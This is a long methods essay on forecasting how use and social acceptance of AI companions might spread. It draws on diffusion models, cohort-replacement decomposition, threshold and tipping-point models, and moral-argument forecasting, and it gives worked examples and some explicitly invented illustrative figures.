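The ceilings are invented, but a reader who saw only the last column might think its values came from the data. Earlier AI products offer little help. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few formal models of how AI spreads, although it cites a study of one American college where people adopted AI 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks suggest.

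### Where the model does not fit companionship

The Bass model describes first purchases, so its cumulative total can never fall. Some measures of AI use have the same property. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts every household that has ever used ChatGPT, whether or not it continued, because people may have moved to a phone app or another chatbot. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but daily use of AI companions can fall, because people get bored, find a partner or decide that the habit is bad for them.

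The usual repair is to subtract a term for people who quit. If users leave at a yearly rate *μ*, the equation becomes

*dF*/*dt* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) − *μF*

With average values of *p* and *q* and a quitting rate of 20 per cent a year, use levels off at 54 per cent of the ceiling. If 60 per cent of adults were willing to have an AI companion, only about 32 per cent would have one at any moment. This version assumes that people who quit are as likely to start again as people who have never tried are to start. If they never came back, use would rise for a while and then fall towards zero.

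Repeated surveys of total use aren't enough to estimate the quitting rate. When *p* is zero, the equation is another logistic curve with growth rate *q* − *μ* and a plateau at 1 − *μ*/*q*. An imitation rate of 0.38 with 10 per cent quitting gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.48 with 20 per cent quitting, but use levels off at 74 per cent of the ceiling in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a pollster has to question the same people again and count how many have stopped. Even then, an equation with a constant quitting rate can't predict a sudden rise in quitting after a scandal.

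The product also changes every year. A dishwasher in 1970 did roughly what one did in 1960, but between one survey and the next a chatbot may gain a voice or a long memory, or its company may make it less affectionate. Langrené and colleagues describe versions of the model that let price affect the speed of adoption or give each generation of a product its own additional adopters. To use them, a forecaster has to predict future prices, release dates and how many new people each release will attract, which replaces one uncertain forecast with several.

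General chatbots create a different problem, because many people who use them for company never decided to adopt a companion. Someone may install ChatGPT for work and start confiding in it months later. If half of adults use chatbots and 12 per cent of those users talk to one daily for company, 6 per cent of adults are daily companion users. If chatbot use spreads to 83 per cent of adults and the 12 per cent stays the same, daily companionship rises to 10 per cent, as in the two surveys above. A forecaster who fitted a curve to this growth would attribute it to people imitating other companion users, although nobody in this example did. Forecasters can avoid this error by separately forecasting chatbot use and the share of users who seek company, which requires two ceilings instead of one.

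Stigma interferes with imitation because people can't copy use they don't know about. In Iris's town, only 40 of the 300 users admit to using it. If people imitate only the users they know about, the effective *q* falls from 0.38 to about 0.05, and after ten years use reaches 32 per cent of its ceiling instead of 81 per cent. If users become more open, imitation could speed up in a way that the earlier data didn't show. If approval depends on the number of users, the forecaster also needs a threshold model of norms. People can also learn from anonymous users online, so the number who admit it to a neighbour may understate how visible the practice is. A model with a term for visibility also needs an estimate of how many users hide their use.

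Each of these repairs is sensible, but together they could easily add five or six unknowns to a curve that two surveys are already too few to estimate. When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible for six innovations, the estimates changed more as new data arrived. MacRae notes that the plain Bass model often outperforms more elaborate versions. A forecaster with only a few surveys would do better to keep the simple curve, run it with several ceilings and publish the ceiling used next to every figure beyond about 2030.

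## Projecting attitudes from survey trends and generational replacement

An adoption curve describes use, so predicting acceptance requires another method. Suppose 30 per cent of adults call AI partners respectable today and 35 per cent do in ten years. Some people may have changed their minds, or the whole increase may have come from older sceptics dying while more accepting teenagers became adults. The second process is easier to predict, because everyone who will turn 18 in the next ten years is already alive and death rates usually change slowly.

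### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from the events of particular years, and a cohort effect from when a person was born. A 70-year-old woman may dislike the idea of AI partners because people become warier as they age, because a scandal was in the news this year, or because she grew up before computers could talk.

One survey can't separate age effects from cohort effects, because everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born in 1955 or 1956. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace the problem to the fact that age equals the survey year minus the birth year. If α is the effect of being a year older and γ is the effect of being born a year later, then a person who is a year older than another in the same survey differs from them by α − γ. If approval falls by half a point with each year of age, ageing could explain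 all of the fall (α = −0.5, γ = 0), birth year could explain all of it (α = 0, γ = 0.5), or both could contribute.

Following the same people for years doesn't solve the problem, because they grow older while events happen around them, and the yearly change in their answers is the sum of the age and period slopes, α + π. Even with decades of repeated surveys, the analyst must assume something about one of the three slopes, and Fosse and Winship found little agreement about what to assume. Straight-line forecasts don't need this assumption, because extending a past trend gives the same prediction however the analyst divides it among the three effects. The division matters only when a forecaster asks whether the trend will last.

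### Firebaugh's decomposition

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a simpler method, which splits a trend into two parts instead of three. It needs at least two surveys that asked the same question. The analyst fits a regression to everyone's answers:

approval = *a* + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

The first coefficient is the yearly change among people born in the same year. The second is the difference in approval, within one survey, between people born a year apart. The two parts of the trend are then

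within-cohort change = *b*₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)

generational replacement = *b*₂ × (mean birth year in the last survey − mean birth year in the first)

Suppose *b*₁ is 0.2 points, *b*₂ is 0.4 points, and the surveys took place in 2026 and 2036. The mean birth year of adults rises by only nine years, from 1978 to 1987, because the population is ageing. Within-cohort change adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and replacement adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points, so approval rises by 5.6 points.

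Age effects can still mislead the analyst. If approval fell by half a point with every year of age and nothing else affected it, *b*₁ would be −0.5 and *b*₂ would be +0.5. Over ten years, the estimates would show replacement raising approval by nearly five points and within-cohort change lowering it by five, even though every generation had the same approval at any given age.

Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, applied the approach to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Individual change and generational replacement both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Replacement contributed steadily, while individual change contributed erratically from one survey to the next.

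### A worked example from 2026

Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong. The survey covered "AI intimacy companions", which ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. Among people aged 18 to 24, 48 per cent thought such companions would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 and about 25 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

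To estimate the effect of replacement, a forecaster needs rates of entry into and exit from the adult population. Suppose that new 18-year-olds make up 1.6 per cent of adults each year and that 1.1 per cent of adults die, which is roughly the American pattern. Suppose also that the newcomers think like today's 18- to 24-year-olds, that those who die think like today's over-55s, that nobody changes their mind, and that the overall average is 36 per cent. The average then rises each year by about

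0.016 × (48 − 36) + 0.011 × (36 − 25) = 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.31 points

The estimate changes little with the assumed overall average, since 34 per cent would give a rise of 0.32 points a year and 40 per cent would give 0.29. Over ten years the average would rise by about three points, which is no more than the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. Generational replacement alone could not produce a majority, because fewer than half of the youngest adults hold this view.

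Other assumptions matter more. The calculation treats the whole age gap as a cohort effect. If half of it comes from ageing, replacement adds only about 0.16 points a year, and if all of it does, replacement adds nothing. But people who die are older on average than the whole group aged 55 and over. If only 15 per cent of those who die held this view, the yearly rise would be 0.42 points.

The youngest adults may not continue the trend toward greater optimism. They were only one point more optimistic than people about ten years older, and they were less optimistic about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing, at 32 per cent compared with 38. A forecaster who drew a straight line from the oldest group to the youngest would miss this.

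The survey also pooled respondents from six very different places. Fifty per cent of Indonesians of all ages expected connection and sexual wellness to improve, compared with 20 per cent of Americans and 9 per cent of Britons. If the Indonesian respondents were younger than the others, some of the age gap would reflect differences between countries. A forecast for the United States should use only the American age groups.

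The question also measures expectation rather than approval, so the figure of a third of a point a year is a guide to how slowly generational replacement works, not a forecast of acceptance.

### How Americans came to accept same-sex relationships

The General Social Survey has asked American adults since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) used Firebaugh's method to split the rise, attributing 27.2 points (about 58 per cent of it) to change within birth cohorts and 17.4 points (about 37 per cent) to younger cohorts replacing older ones. The few remaining points arise because the method fits straight lines to a trend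 that wasn't perfectly straight.

They also split the history into three periods. The yearly rates below come from dividing their figures by the length of each period.

| Period | Within-cohort change | Per year | Replacement | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | −0.3 | +4.8 points | +0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +0.9 | +4.9 points | +0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +1.3 | +8.2 points | +0.5 |

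Generational replacement added between a quarter and half a point a year throughout, close to the estimate for AI romance. In the first period, within-cohort change was negative and almost cancelled this out, a pattern that a pure age effect would also produce. A forecaster in 1991 could reasonably have concluded that young people were tolerant but would become less so as they aged. From then on, most cohorts grew more accepting as they aged, and within-cohort change later became the main cause of the rise.

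Generational replacement changes attitudes partly because younger cohorts differ from older ones in education, religious attendance and family structure. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for such differences, the replacement effect over the whole period fell by 46 per cent. If those social trends had stopped, much of the replacement effect might have stopped too.

Studies of same-sex marriage itself reached similar conclusions. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only about a third of the rise in support to generational replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults between 1988 and 2018, found that the rise was mainly a period effect. In Pew Research Center polling described in The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17 per cent in 2003 to 31 per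 cent in 2013. No young people can join that generation, so unless opponents died much faster than supporters, many of its members must have changed their minds.

Pew also asked people why they had changed their minds, and about a third said it was because they knew someone who was gay. A similar process could raise acceptance of AI partners, but only if the people who have them tell their friends.

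### How often adults change their minds

Attitudes to same-sex relationships may be a poor guide to other attitudes. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey, using people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compared two explanations for a changed answer. One is that the person has changed her mind and will keep the new view. The other is that she has a settled view, gave an unusual answer because of a passing mood or a misread question, and will tend to return to her old one.

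The third interview distinguishes people who change their minds for good from those who only waver around a settled view. If the change is lasting, the second answer predicts the third better than the first answer does. If people are only wavering, the first and second answers predict the third equally well.

Between the first two interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. If all 257 had just been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample.

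About 40 per cent of the 183 items showed no sign of lasting change. The share of people who changed permanently was below 1 per cent for most items and never above 5 per cent. The results support the view that most attitudes settle early in life and that societies change mainly as generations replace one another.

A small share of people changing their views can still matter to a forecaster. If all 18 people in the abortion example had moved in the same direction, average opinion would have shifted by 0.8 points in two years, slightly faster than replacement moves opinion in the YouGov example. Individual change has little effect on most averages partly because people move in both directions and their changes cancel out.

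The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Public behaviour such as churchgoing and party membership also changed more durably than private opinions, perhaps because people who join a congregation make friends who expect to see them again. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only adults aged 30 or under showed lasting change. AI companionship could fit the first two exceptions if it became a prominent political issue or a more public habit, and it could fit the third because many of its users are young.

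Support for legalising marijuana and support for same-sex marriage had both risen considerably, but people gave consistent answers about marijuana and showed little lasting individual change, so Kiley and Vaisey concluded that replacement was the main cause of that shift. However, their method can't detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount. Replacement added at most about half a point a year to acceptance of same-sex relationships, so if support for legalisation rose several times faster than that, many people must have changed their minds together.

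Four years may also be too short to observe slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies of long-running panels find that attitudes change after major life events, although studies of shorter panels had led researchers to think such changes were rare. A man who finds AI partners absurd at 40 might feel differently at 75, after his wife has died. If many people changed their minds in this way, the scepticism of over-55s in 2026 would be a poor guide to the attitudes of over-55s in 2050.

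*Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* found that demographic change could explain about a third of the shift in a typical American attitude, and seldom all of it. The share may depend on how easily people can talk about the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* found the pattern its title describes in surveys from several countries. AI romance is an awkward subject for many people, which would favour slow change, but attitudes toward homosexuality changed quickly even though that subject was once at least as awkward.

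### Are the young simply more accepting?

Replacement raises acceptance only if young people are more accepting than the people they replace. The YouGov figures suggest that young people are more optimistic, but surveys that come closer to measuring approval give different results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* describes a survey of 2,000 American adults under 40. Among those without a partner, 74 per cent of Generation Z (the youngest adults) and 67 per cent of Millennials (the generation before them) opposed or felt uncomfortable with the idea of an AI romantic partner. Almost the same share of each group was open to the idea, at 7 and 8 per cent, so the groups differed mainly in how many had mixed feelings.

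Like Verasight's question, this one was about people's own love lives, and the comparison covers only single people. Many Millennials have already married, and those who are still single may be unusually open to alternatives. The survey therefore doesn't show that Generation Z as a whole is less accepting, but it also doesn't support the assumption that each new cohort will be more accepting.

Use and disapproval were both highest among the youngest adults in a July 2026 poll of 2,000 Americans by Talker Research (2026).

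| | Has had a flirty or romantic chat with AI | Says flirting with AI is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 11% | 24% |
| Generation Z | 27% | 36% |

Only 16 per cent of Millennials, 9 per cent of Generation X and 2 per cent of baby boomers had flirted with a chatbot. A forecaster who looked only at use would expect acceptance to rise quickly as Generation Z grew older, but one who looked only at the second column might expect it to fall.

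Talker Research describes the 36 per cent as people who consider AI romance a "dealbreaker", but people can call something cheating without objecting to it in general. Most people would call an affair with a colleague cheating but have no objection to two single colleagues falling in love. Someone who regards a chatbot as a toy has little reason to be jealous of it, so young people may be more likely to call flirting with one cheating because they take relationships with AI more seriously. To test this, a pollster would have to ask separately about single people and people with partners.

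Young Britons also worry more about AI companions than older Britons do. YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low* found that 54 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 had ethical concerns about them, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 55 and over. About half of the younger group worried about emotional dependency, compared with 23 per cent of the older group. Young people's greater familiarity with AI companions may explain part of the difference, since people who have heard little about a product have had less chance to worry about it.

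These answers are consistent if young adults are more willing to try AI companions, more hopeful that they could help lonely people, and more alert to the harm. But they don't show whether young adults are more or less accepting than older adults. Until a survey asks adults of all ages whether it is acceptable for another person to have an AI partner, forecasters can't be sure that generational replacement will raise acceptance.

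### When to extend a trend

Attitudes toward same-sex relationships can also test simple forecasts. Suppose one forecaster in 1991 and another in 2002 each tried to predict the share of Americans who would say in 2018 that such relations were not wrong at all. The table uses levels and rates calculated from Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures for the period just before each forecast.

| Method | Forecast made in 1991 | Forecast made in 2002 |
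|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 32% |
| Replacement continues, nobody changes their mind | 23% | 39% |
| Whole trend continues | 21% | 57% |
| Outcome in 2018 | 58% | 58% |

Forecasts made from 1991 data failed badly with every method, because opinion had barely moved for 18 years and the trend gave no sign of the coming change. From 2002 data, a straight line was accurate to within about two points, while a forecast of no change missed by 26. Generational replacement alone beat the no-change forecast both times but predicted only a small part of the rise. The trend method worked once it had 11 years of rapid change to extend, much as Silver's model of state votes on marriage did.

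Trends can also reverse. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, about 1.7 points a year. A forecast that extended this trend would have predicted 78 per cent for 2026. Support was 65 per cent, so that forecast would have been 13 points too high, and a forecast of no change from 2022 would have been six points too high. Among Republicans, support fell from 55 to 37 per cent, far too fast to be caused by generational replacement.

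For an attitude picked at random, a forecast of no change is a good starting point. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared hundreds of questions that American surveys had repeated over at least ten years. Most attitudes were fairly stable, and none had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. In 1972, 48.9 per cent of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9 per cent did. A forecast of no change would have been off by five percentage points after 44 years.

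A forecaster who kept extending the latest trend in abortion attitudes would have done much worse. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* found that opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, more conservative again around the turn of the century, and then gradually more liberal. The generations barely differed, so generational replacement would have been almost no help in predicting these shifts.

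Sampling error sets a minimum size for a trend worth extending. Suppose that a forecaster has two polls taken *T* years apart, each with standard error *s*, and wants to look *h* years ahead. If the true trend is a steady *b* points a year, extending the line through the two polls gives a smaller expected squared error than predicting no change when

|*b*| > (*s*/*T*) × √(2(*T* + *h*)/*h*)

For polls of 1,000 people, *s* is about 1.5 points. Forecasting ten years ahead from polls two years apart requires a trend of at least 1.2 points a year. With polls five years apart the minimum is about 0.5 points, and with polls ten years apart it is 0.3. A trend as slow as generational replacement in the YouGov example is therefore barely worth extending even after a decade of polling. The formula assumes that the trend stays constant, so in practice the minimum should be higher.

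Opinions about AI can change much faster than generational replacement alone would change them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Replacement, at a third of a point a year, would take about twelve years to produce that rise. The rise could be a real period effect or partly a difference between samples, and one year of change is too little to extrapolate from.

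Surveys do not yet provide a trend in acceptance of AI partners to extend, so a forecaster should start from no change and add a small allowance for generational replacement if a survey shows that young people are more accepting. Suppose that acceptance is 36 per cent and replacement adds three points in ten years, giving a central forecast of 39 per cent. If people also changed their minds as fast as Americans did about same-sex relationships after 2002, acceptance would reach about 52 per cent. If acceptance instead fell by as much as support for same-sex marriage has since 2022, it would be about 30 per cent. Replacement accounts for only three points of this 22-point range.

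## Judging whether a norm will shift suddenly, slowly or in reverse

Generational replacement is slow, so most of the uncertainty in a ten-year forecast of acceptance comes from the possibility that many people will change their position at about the same time, perhaps because they are watching one another. A norm has a tipping point if it starts to spread by itself once a certain share of people have adopted it. Models of tipping explain how a norm that has barely moved for years can change quickly, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will.

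### A crowd of 100 people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

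If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, too small a change for any survey of the crowd's attitudes to detect.

If *r*(*t*) is the share of people taking part at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

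*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation was just below 12.2, about six people rioted, and when it was just above, nearly everyone did. In the Bass model, people also imitate one another, but the rate at which non-users adopt rises smoothly with the number of users, so a tiny change in the population can't have such a large effect.

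In Iris's town, 40 of the 300 users are open about their use. Suppose that the most willing of the other 260 would speak up once she knew of 42 open users, the next once he knew of 43, and so on. If one open user moved to town, nothing would change, but if two did, all 260 would speak up, one after another. To predict this, a forecaster would have to know people's thresholds to within one person, and most people probably don't know their own.

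This extreme sensitivity partly reflects an assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people with thresholds drawn at random from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people acted against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time, every group reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone always acted early and filled the gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took only 10 steps.

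A country may therefore be more predictable than a small crowd. But when a group had too few people willing to go first, random errors made its outcome less predictable by sometimes setting off a cascade that would otherwise have failed. A step in the simulation also has no fixed length in months or years, so the simulation can't be used to predict when even a predictable cascade will happen.

### Hidden preferences

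People's thresholds can fall for years without any visible change in behaviour. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained surprise revolutions by distinguishing private preferences, which people would express in a secret ballot, from the public preferences they declare to others. In his model, a person's private preference *x* runs from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and *S* is the share of support she expects the opposition to have. She publicly backs the opposition when

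*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. (Kuran's *F* is unrelated to Granovetter's.) The more she privately dislikes the government, the smaller the opposition needs to be for her to join it. If many people come to dislike the government but each thinks the opposition is weak, they will all stay quiet until some minor event makes the opposition look stronger.

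In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. But Kuran chose revolutions because they had surprised people, so his cases can't show how often hidden discontent exists without leading to a revolution.

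Some of the same conditions apply to AI companionship. In Iris's town, 150 adults think a relationship with her is respectable, but if they all assume that their neighbours disapprove, few will say so. An anonymous survey could reveal their views much more safely than a poll could reveal discontent under a dictatorship. The forecaster would then know that a sudden shift was possible, but not which event would start it. If the forecaster gives a triggering event a 5 per cent chance each year, the chance of a shift within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even though a shift in any particular year is unlikely.

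### Tipping in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether tipping points exist outside models. The experimenters recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people working for them who always used a different name.

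In five of the groups these committed people made up 21 per cent or less, and on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and 72 to 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In their model, the tipping point rises as people take more past interactions into account. Other researchers have proposed figures from 10 to 40 per cent.

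Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether a threshold model could predict tipping. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, so each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for differing from the others. The model predicted outcomes accurately for 96 per cent of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that harmed the group persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk.

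The 96 per cent figure is evidence that the theory works when a researcher knows what everyone stands to gain and lose, which nobody knows outside a laboratory. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is hard to tell from ordinary observation whether a norm reflects what people currently want or has persisted after they stopped supporting it.

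Intimacy with AI also differs from naming a face, so the 25 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to its acceptance. Participants in the naming experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Someone with an AI partner doesn't need a neighbour to have one too, and a neighbour who thinks the relationship is wrong won't change his mind for a small payment. There may also be as many committed opponents as committed supporters, whereas the experiment had a committed minority on only one side.

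Visibility also matters, because the committed participants displayed the new name in every round. Thirty per cent of the town uses Iris, which is above Centola's tipping point, but only 4 per cent do so openly. Rainie's 27 per cent, which includes people who only wanted entertainment, also doesn't mean a norm is about to tip. The experiments apply better to disclosure than to use, because the social consequences of admitting to an AI partner depend directly on how many others have done so.

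An experiment about office work provides some evidence that norms affect how people feel about using AI. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine being a new analyst whose client disliked a report. Participants reported more regret if the analyst had consulted an AI tool than if he had consulted a senior colleague, but the difference was smaller when using AI was normal in the office. People who expect less regret once a practice is common have a reason to wait for others to go first, as the threshold model assumes.

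### Forecasting direction from moral arguments

Unlike threshold models, moral argument theory predicts which side will win. It holds that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. Liberals therefore drift towards the position that the widely accepted arguments support. Conservatives then encounter that position more often and follow, at a rate proportional to the gap between the two groups.

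To turn this into a forecast, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, showed people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and asked which ones could justify each side of an issue. A position's argument advantage is the share of people who chose a harm, fairness or liberty argument for it minus the share who chose the same argument for the opposite side, averaged over all such arguments. It runs from −1 to 1. The forecast is

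log-odds later = log-odds now + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the share who hold the opinion to the share who don't. The researchers estimated α and β from past trends across many issues and compared the method with two naive benchmarks, using questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points.

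| Test | No change | Trend continues | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in 2018 from 2010 data, 63 items | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Registered forecast for 2021, 60 items | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| The 2021 forecast without 14 items linked to major events | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

The 2018 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers measured the arguments well after 2010, when respondents could already see which opinions were gaining ground. The 2021 forecast is a fairer test because they registered it before the survey's results came out. It reduced the squared error by only 9 per cent compared with predicting no change, which was no better than extending the trend. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 per cent of the items, compared with 60 per cent for the trend and 50 per cent for guessing.

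The pandemic made that test harder because the survey moved from home interviews to the internet and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol also seem to have moved opinion suddenly. On free speech for people who advocate military rule, the argument forecast did worse than a forecast of no change. Removing the 14 affected items makes the method look better, but the researchers chose those items after seeing the results. A forecaster can't know in advance which events to exclude.

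A broader study, *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), compared argument advantages with changes in opinion on 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation between issues. The opinion data already existed, so this wasn't a forecast. The table below applies the average worldwide rate of change for six of the issues to a practice that 30 per cent of people accept today.

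| Position | Argument advantage | Acceptance after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | +0.57 | 45% |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | +0.47 | 25% |
| Abortion can be justified | +0.20 | 35% |
| Adultery can be justified | +0.07 | 25% |
| Lying can be justified | +0.01 | 29% |
| Keeping found money can be justified | 0.00 | 38% |

The theory fails most clearly on immigrant rights, which had a large argument advantage but lost support. The last three rows matter more for AI companionship. The theory predicts little change when neither side has much of an advantage, but at these rates acceptance of keeping found money would rise by eight points in ten years and acceptance of adultery would fall by five.

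### Harm arguments on both sides

AI companionship wasn't among the 33 issues, so we have to guess its argument advantage. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main claims that other researchers and public bodies have made. Supporters say that AI companions offer emotional support, validation and help with self-development. Critics warn of excessive attachment, psychosis and a decline in people's social skills. Most of these are arguments about harm, which should persuade almost everyone according to the theory, so they push public opinion in both directions. Supporters can also argue that adults should be free to choose their relationships, and critics can argue that children need protection.

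The score may depend on whom respondents have in mind. In an invented example, people rate how well each kind of argument applies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Argument | Lonely adult: for, against | 14-year-old: for, against |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Fairness | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Liberty | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| Argument advantage | +0.13 | −0.17 |

On these ratings, the theory would predict growing acceptance of AI companions for adults and falling acceptance for teenagers. A survey question about whether AI companions are acceptable, with no mention of age, would mix the two, and the answers might change whenever news coverage shifted from lonely pensioners to children. Measuring the actual scores would take few ratings, since Strimling and colleagues needed only about 200 for each issue in their global study. However, a score close to zero would still give little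 indication of which way acceptance will move.

The theory also assumes that the arguments stay the same. That is reasonable for adultery, which people have debated for centuries. But the effects of AI companions are still uncertain, and a good study showing that they relieve or worsen loneliness, or a redesign of the product, could change which side has the better argument.

Finally, people have to talk about the subject. Strimling told Nautilus that the process can't work "unless people are actually discussing it". If users keep their AI partners secret, most people will hear about AI companionship from companies, critics and news reports, and the arguments of satisfied users may have little influence.

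### How acceptance could reverse

A cascade can also run backwards. Granovetter noted that if some rioters leave, others may find that too few remain and leave as well, which he called a "reverse bandwagon". A scandal could start one among people who approve of AI companions mainly because they think others do. Disclosure is harder to reverse, since people who have told their neighbours about an AI companion can't take that knowledge back. After a scandal, people might therefore know more users of AI companions than before but approve of them less.

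A moral panic, in which public alarm grows out of proportion to the harm, could reduce acceptance, just as justified alarm could. A forecaster can predict the fall without deciding whether the alarm is justified, but the answer may affect how long the fall lasts. Strimling and colleagues assume that single events affect opinion only for a limited time. That is plausible for a news story that turns out to be exaggerated, but less plausible if the harm is real or political parties take opposing sides. American support for same-sex marriage had not returned to its 2022 peak four years later.

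In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over human roles without serious opposition. He argues that people form movements against new technologies and resist pressure to adopt them, so adoption may stall or reverse. He relies on historical analogies and gives no probabilities, but his argument is a good reason to include a possible reversal in any long-range forecast.

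Companies can reverse adoption more quickly than public opinion can. OpenAI's GPT-5 update in August 2025 provoked a backlash among people with AI companions. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly because of concerns about AI companionship. Lee and colleagues studied 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public, and some responded by moving their companions to another company's system.

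These participants were unusually committed, so casual users might have stopped. Either way, if people use a product less after a company withdraws a feature, that is weak evidence that acceptance has fallen. The company may have withdrawn the feature because it feared a lawsuit, or because legislators were responding to an incident, while most people's opinions stayed the same.

### Indicators to watch

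A forecaster who can't predict what will trigger a sudden shift can still monitor whether the conditions for one are developing. Pollsters could track these conditions by repeating several questions based on the models each year.

| Indicator | What to ask | Reading that makes a sudden rise more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between private and perceived approval | Is it acceptable for another adult to have an AI partner? How many of every 100 adults would agree? | Many approve, but most people guess that few do |
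| Willingness to disclose | Would you tell a friend? Would you if you knew five others who had? | Many users say that a few more open users would be enough |
| Visibility | Do you know anyone who has an AI partner? | The share rises quickly |
| Expected penalty | Would you think less of a colleague who had one? Would others? | People expect harsher treatment than they would give |

The gap between private and perceived approval is informative only alongside the level of private approval. If 45 per cent of adults approve and the average guess is 15 per cent, publishing the true figure could embolden many people. If 8 per cent approve and the average guess is 3 per cent, there is little hidden support to reveal. When people overestimate approval, acceptance could fall if a poll or scandal exposes how weak the support is.

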